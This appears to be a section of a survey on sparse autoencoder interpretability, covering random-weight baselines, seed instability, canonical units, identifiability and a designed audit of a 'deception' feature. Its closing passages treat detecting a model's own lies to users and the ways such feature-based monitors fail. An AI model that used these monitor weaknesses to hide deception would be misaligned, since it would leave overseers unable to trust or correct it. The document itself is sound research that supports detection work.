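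In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped at many layers, while the version with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low.

A short calculation suggests why random weights don't destroy the patterns that an SAE finds. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

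Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover z. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random nonlinear layers can also preserve this sparse structure or strengthen it.

The input structure that survives in a random network's activations is mostly token identity. One feature from a fully randomised model fired on "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in "Christian leaders". A label such as "the word 'Christian'" would correctly describe when this feature fires, but it wouldn't show that the model represents religion. A network with random weights has no learned computation that could use the concept.

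Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and this revealed a difference between trained and randomised models that the label scores had not shown. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features that fired on many different tokens still had accurate labels. In randomised models, features stayed closer to single tokens, and labels became less accurate as the spread increased. Comparison with a randomised model is therefore more important for a feature accurately labelled "the word 'lie'" than for one accurately labelled as deception expressed in many different words.

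Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models. They cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The result from Heap and colleagues undermines average scores as proof, but a particular feature can still pass a test that no feature of a random network would pass.

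### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model but makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had frozen random decoder vectors. The second had frozen random encoder vectors, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

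The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token. Probe accuracy measures how well a single feature, chosen for each concept, classifies text by that concept.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
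| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the 0.69 comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did that well on both. Across all the layers and models tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

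The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and f a useful direction perpendicular to it. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine of 0.6 with f, so training can give every feature a large component along a learned direction. The encoder is trained without restriction, and label scores depend only on when a feature fires, so it isn't surprising that this version scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The random encoder is the stricter control for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

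That 30% is still a problem for anyone who relies on label scores, because nobody trained those features to respond to anything in particular. Labels from the restricted SAEs included "terms related to measurements and quantities". The random directions in BERT that produced consistent top passages are an earlier example of the same problem.

The RAVEL comparison is informative only where trained SAEs do well. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 0.5, so these near-ties may only show that none of the SAEs could do the task.

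Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs. They recommend reporting the same baselines for any new type of SAE. The earlier paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives some support to trained dictionaries. Its learned features consistently had better label scores than the baselines, even on randomly chosen text, where high activations are less common. For a single label, the useful comparison would be with a random SAE's best feature for the same concept, since a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will usually contain one that correlates with that concept.

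### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovers the variables that a model uses, training it again should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They trained two SAEs, with 32,768 features each, on the same outputs of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, in the same order. They then paired the features one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

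Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, and compared the features they learned. Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

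Many unmatched features still had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments inside longer words. Features that recurred across more seeds had better labels on average, but a good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

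Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features recurred.

One-to-one matching can also make two dictionaries look more different than they are. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for deception and another splits it into three perpendicular features for fraud, false promises and disguise. If the single vector is an equal mixture of the three, its cosine with each is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The deception feature would then have no match at a threshold of 0.7, although the second SAE contains the same information.

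Seed instability therefore rules out treating one dictionary as the complete list of a model's concepts. It is weaker evidence against any particular feature, because one SAE may have found something real that another missed. Finding the same feature across seeds also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Random networks keep consistent information about tokens, so SAEs could plausibly find a feature for the word "Christian" repeatedly in a network that doesn't use it.

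Features can also recur across SAEs because of how the SAEs were trained. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed. After 5% of training, one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as it ever would, but most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions. Features in two Gemma Scope SAEs may therefore be similar partly because the SAEs shared a starting point.

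### The search for canonical units

Researchers have hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's basic concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mostly on GPT-2 Small.

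Moving a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller SAE is complete. If the reconstruction improves, the feature added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE is now counting the same information twice. Features that resembled nothing in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size.

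The test of atomicity used a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of on a model's internal states. The meta-SAE reconstructed 49,152 decoder vectors from 2,304 components, using about four per vector. It split the vector for "Albert Einstein" into components for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's components, a language model picked the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

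Sparsity can explain why large SAEs learn features for combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE could use six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could use nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Both SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so we can't tell from the reconstruction which set of variables the model uses.

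However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and the remaining 45% could include much of what is specific to Einstein. Even an exact decomposition wouldn't rule out that the model uses the combined concept, because a later layer could respond to "blue square" as a unit even if the direction for "blue square" were the sum of those for "blue" and "square". An interchange intervention could help by testing whether the model changes the colour and the shape separately or only together.

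Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the SAE size that suits their task. They do not claim that canonical units are impossible, and they did not study very large SAEs. Researchers who accept these conclusions can still use a feature to monitor or steer a model, as long as they do not present it as one of the model's own basic concepts.

### Which claims the evidence can settle

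Joshi and colleagues argue that these problems all arise because researchers report one explanation of what a feature is when several fit the same SAE training objective, label score or steering result. They borrow a term from statistics and call a claim identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence agrees on it.

Accurate reconstruction alone does little to identify which concepts a model represents. An autoencoder with activations z_1 and z_2 could store z_1 + z_2 and z_1 − z_2 instead and reconstruct its input equally well, because the decoder can undo the mixture. If z_1 stood for "speech" and z_2 for "music", each new activation would blend the two. A preference for sparse activations rules out many such mixtures, but the coloured shapes example shows that it doesn't always select the right description.

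They propose more varied data or stronger assumptions as a remedy. They cite sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under stated conditions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. The guarantee fails if two concepts always change together in the data, as lies and thrillers did in the toy example.

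Steering provides evidence that a direction is a variable the model itself uses if the effect carries over to different kinds of text, is limited to a narrow part of the model's behaviour and combines predictably with other interventions.

The main reply, from Neel Nanda and colleagues, is that interpretability methods should be judged by whether they succeed at well-chosen practical tasks. If steering reliably reduces deceptive answers, it may not matter whether the direction is the model's own variable for deception. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task predicts success elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail in other settings. They point to classifiers based on SAE features that stopped working when the type of text changed.

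Both sides are partly right because they are defending different claims. Someone who relies on a "deception" feature to catch a new kind of lie needs a representational claim, but someone who steers a model only under conditions like those already tested doesn't. The formal guarantees, however, depend on conditions that are hard to check for a large model's training text. Joshi and colleagues' standard is also very strict, since even an interchange intervention shows only what happens under a particular edit.

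### A published matrix of methods and claims

*Case Study*, the assessment on the Mechanistic Validity website, contains a matrix showing which claims each method supports. The page has no named author and reports no experiments of its own, so the matrix is best read as an anonymous reviewer's judgement. These are its entries for the claims discussed here. A dash means the method doesn't address the claim, and ∅ marks an empty or invalid combination.

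| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | Partial, for strong features | — | ∅ |
| Clamping | — | Partial, for strong features | ∅ |
| Comparison across seeds | — | — | Partial |
| Max-activating examples | — | — | Circular |
| Decoder projection | — | — | Partial |

Using max-activating examples to support a label is circular only when the same passages suggested the label. New passages can support a claim about when the feature fires, but the matrix has no column for that claim. The page describes tests on closely related text as rare, which the 2026 work on supposed reasoning features has begun to change.

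"Partial" seems too generous for decoder projection. The projected tokens describe a feature's direct effect on the output, so they fit better under sufficiency. However, Liu and Deng's 2026 ablation check did test whether this direct path is active during normal processing, although with weak controls, so the page is out of date in calling this untested.

The page describes most of an SAE's features as untested by ablation. Cho and colleagues have since tested single-token features on a large scale and found mostly tiny effects, and Hoang and Chatterjee found that effects vary with context. "Partial" therefore remains reasonable and now has more evidence behind it.

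The page wrongly describes the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration as clamping a feature to about five times its typical activation, and output as becoming incoherent at ten times or more. Templeton and colleagues used ten times the feature's maximum for that demonstration, and saw endless repetition at around 100 times. The page also lists side effects as unmeasured, although Durmus and colleagues measured them in 2024.

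The "partial" rating for comparison across seeds is defensible only as evidence that a feature isn't an accident of one training run. Chanin and colleagues compared SAE features with probes for first letters, and Makelov and colleagues compared them with a supervised dictionary, so the page's claim that nobody has compared SAE features with the results of other methods is wrong.

The ∅ entries are too strict in one respect, because ablation and clamping can count against a representational claim even though they can't establish one by themselves. If a model depends on a feature to recognise lies, removing that feature should affect this ability unless something else compensates. The matrix's largest gap is the lack of a row for interchange interventions, which provide the most direct evidence about representation.

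### An audit of the label "deception"

Suppose someone labels a feature "deception" after reading its top twenty passages, all of which contain a lie. An audit might compare that label with three alternatives: "fiction", because stories contain many lies; "sarcasm", because sarcastic remarks are literally false; and "negation", because liars often deny things.

First, the researcher collects texts on which the labels make different predictions. People who haven't seen the feature's activations should write them.

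| Text | "Deception" | "Fiction" | "Sarcasm" | "Negation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller who knows that a car's brakes have failed emails a buyer that they work | On | Off | Off | Off |
| An honest character in a novel describes her garden | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Two friends stand in a downpour and one says "lovely weather" | Off | Off | On | Off |
| An accurate notice says that a shop isn't open on Sundays | Off | Off | Off | On |

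The first text has to reveal that the seller knows about the brakes before it quotes the email. Otherwise the model cannot recognise the lie at the point where the feature should fire.

Before running any test, the researcher writes down which results would count against the label. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but choosing them afterwards would let almost any result pass.

| Method | Result that would count against "deception" |
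|---|---|
| Max-activating examples | In a new corpus without fiction, fewer than half of the top passages contain a lie |
| Activation on the texts above | The feature fires on more than a fifth of the honest texts, or on fewer than half of the lies |
| Decoder projection | The top tokens clearly fit a rival, such as "chapter" and "novel", or "not" and "never" |
| Ablation | The model gets no worse at identifying liars than when the researcher removes control features |
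| Clamping within the normal range | A judge who doesn't know the proposed label matches the output to a rival more often than to "deception" |
| Interchange | Copying the activation from a truthful version of a text rarely changes the answer to "Is the speaker lying?" |

These failures don't all count equally against the label, and an unreadable token list would count for little. The feature might not fire on some lies because a more specific feature, such as one for insurance fraud, has absorbed those cases. Ablating it might have no effect because other features are redundant with it. The researcher should therefore also test a group of features chosen in advance. Neither absorption nor redundancy could explain why the feature fires on honest fiction, and a high rate of such errors would be hard to reconcile with the label.

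The interchange test needs pairs of texts that differ as little as possible. For example, Ana tells a buyer in both texts that the brakes work, but in one she knows they have failed and in the other she knows they work. The researcher copies the feature's activation from the honest text to the dishonest one and asks the model whether Ana is lying. As controls, the researcher also asks whether the text is a story, whether Ana is joking, and whether she denied anything.

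Suppose the answer about lying changes in 12 of 100 pairs, and the answers to the control questions stay the same 97% of the time. The combined RAVEL score is (0.12 + 0.97)/2 = 0.545. This is above the 0.5 that an intervention with no effect would score, but the model still recognised the lie in 88 pairs. The two rates need to be reported separately, because a feature with almost no effect will still score almost perfectly on the control questions.

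A feature that passed all of these tests could still fail to detect the model's own lies. The texts describe lies told by other people, which a model might represent separately from its own intention to mislead a user. Testing whether the feature detects the model's lies would require a new set of pairs in which the model has the same information and gives a user either a true answer or one it can be shown to know is false. If the feature fired on Ana's lies but not on the model's own, "someone in the text is lying" would be the better label.
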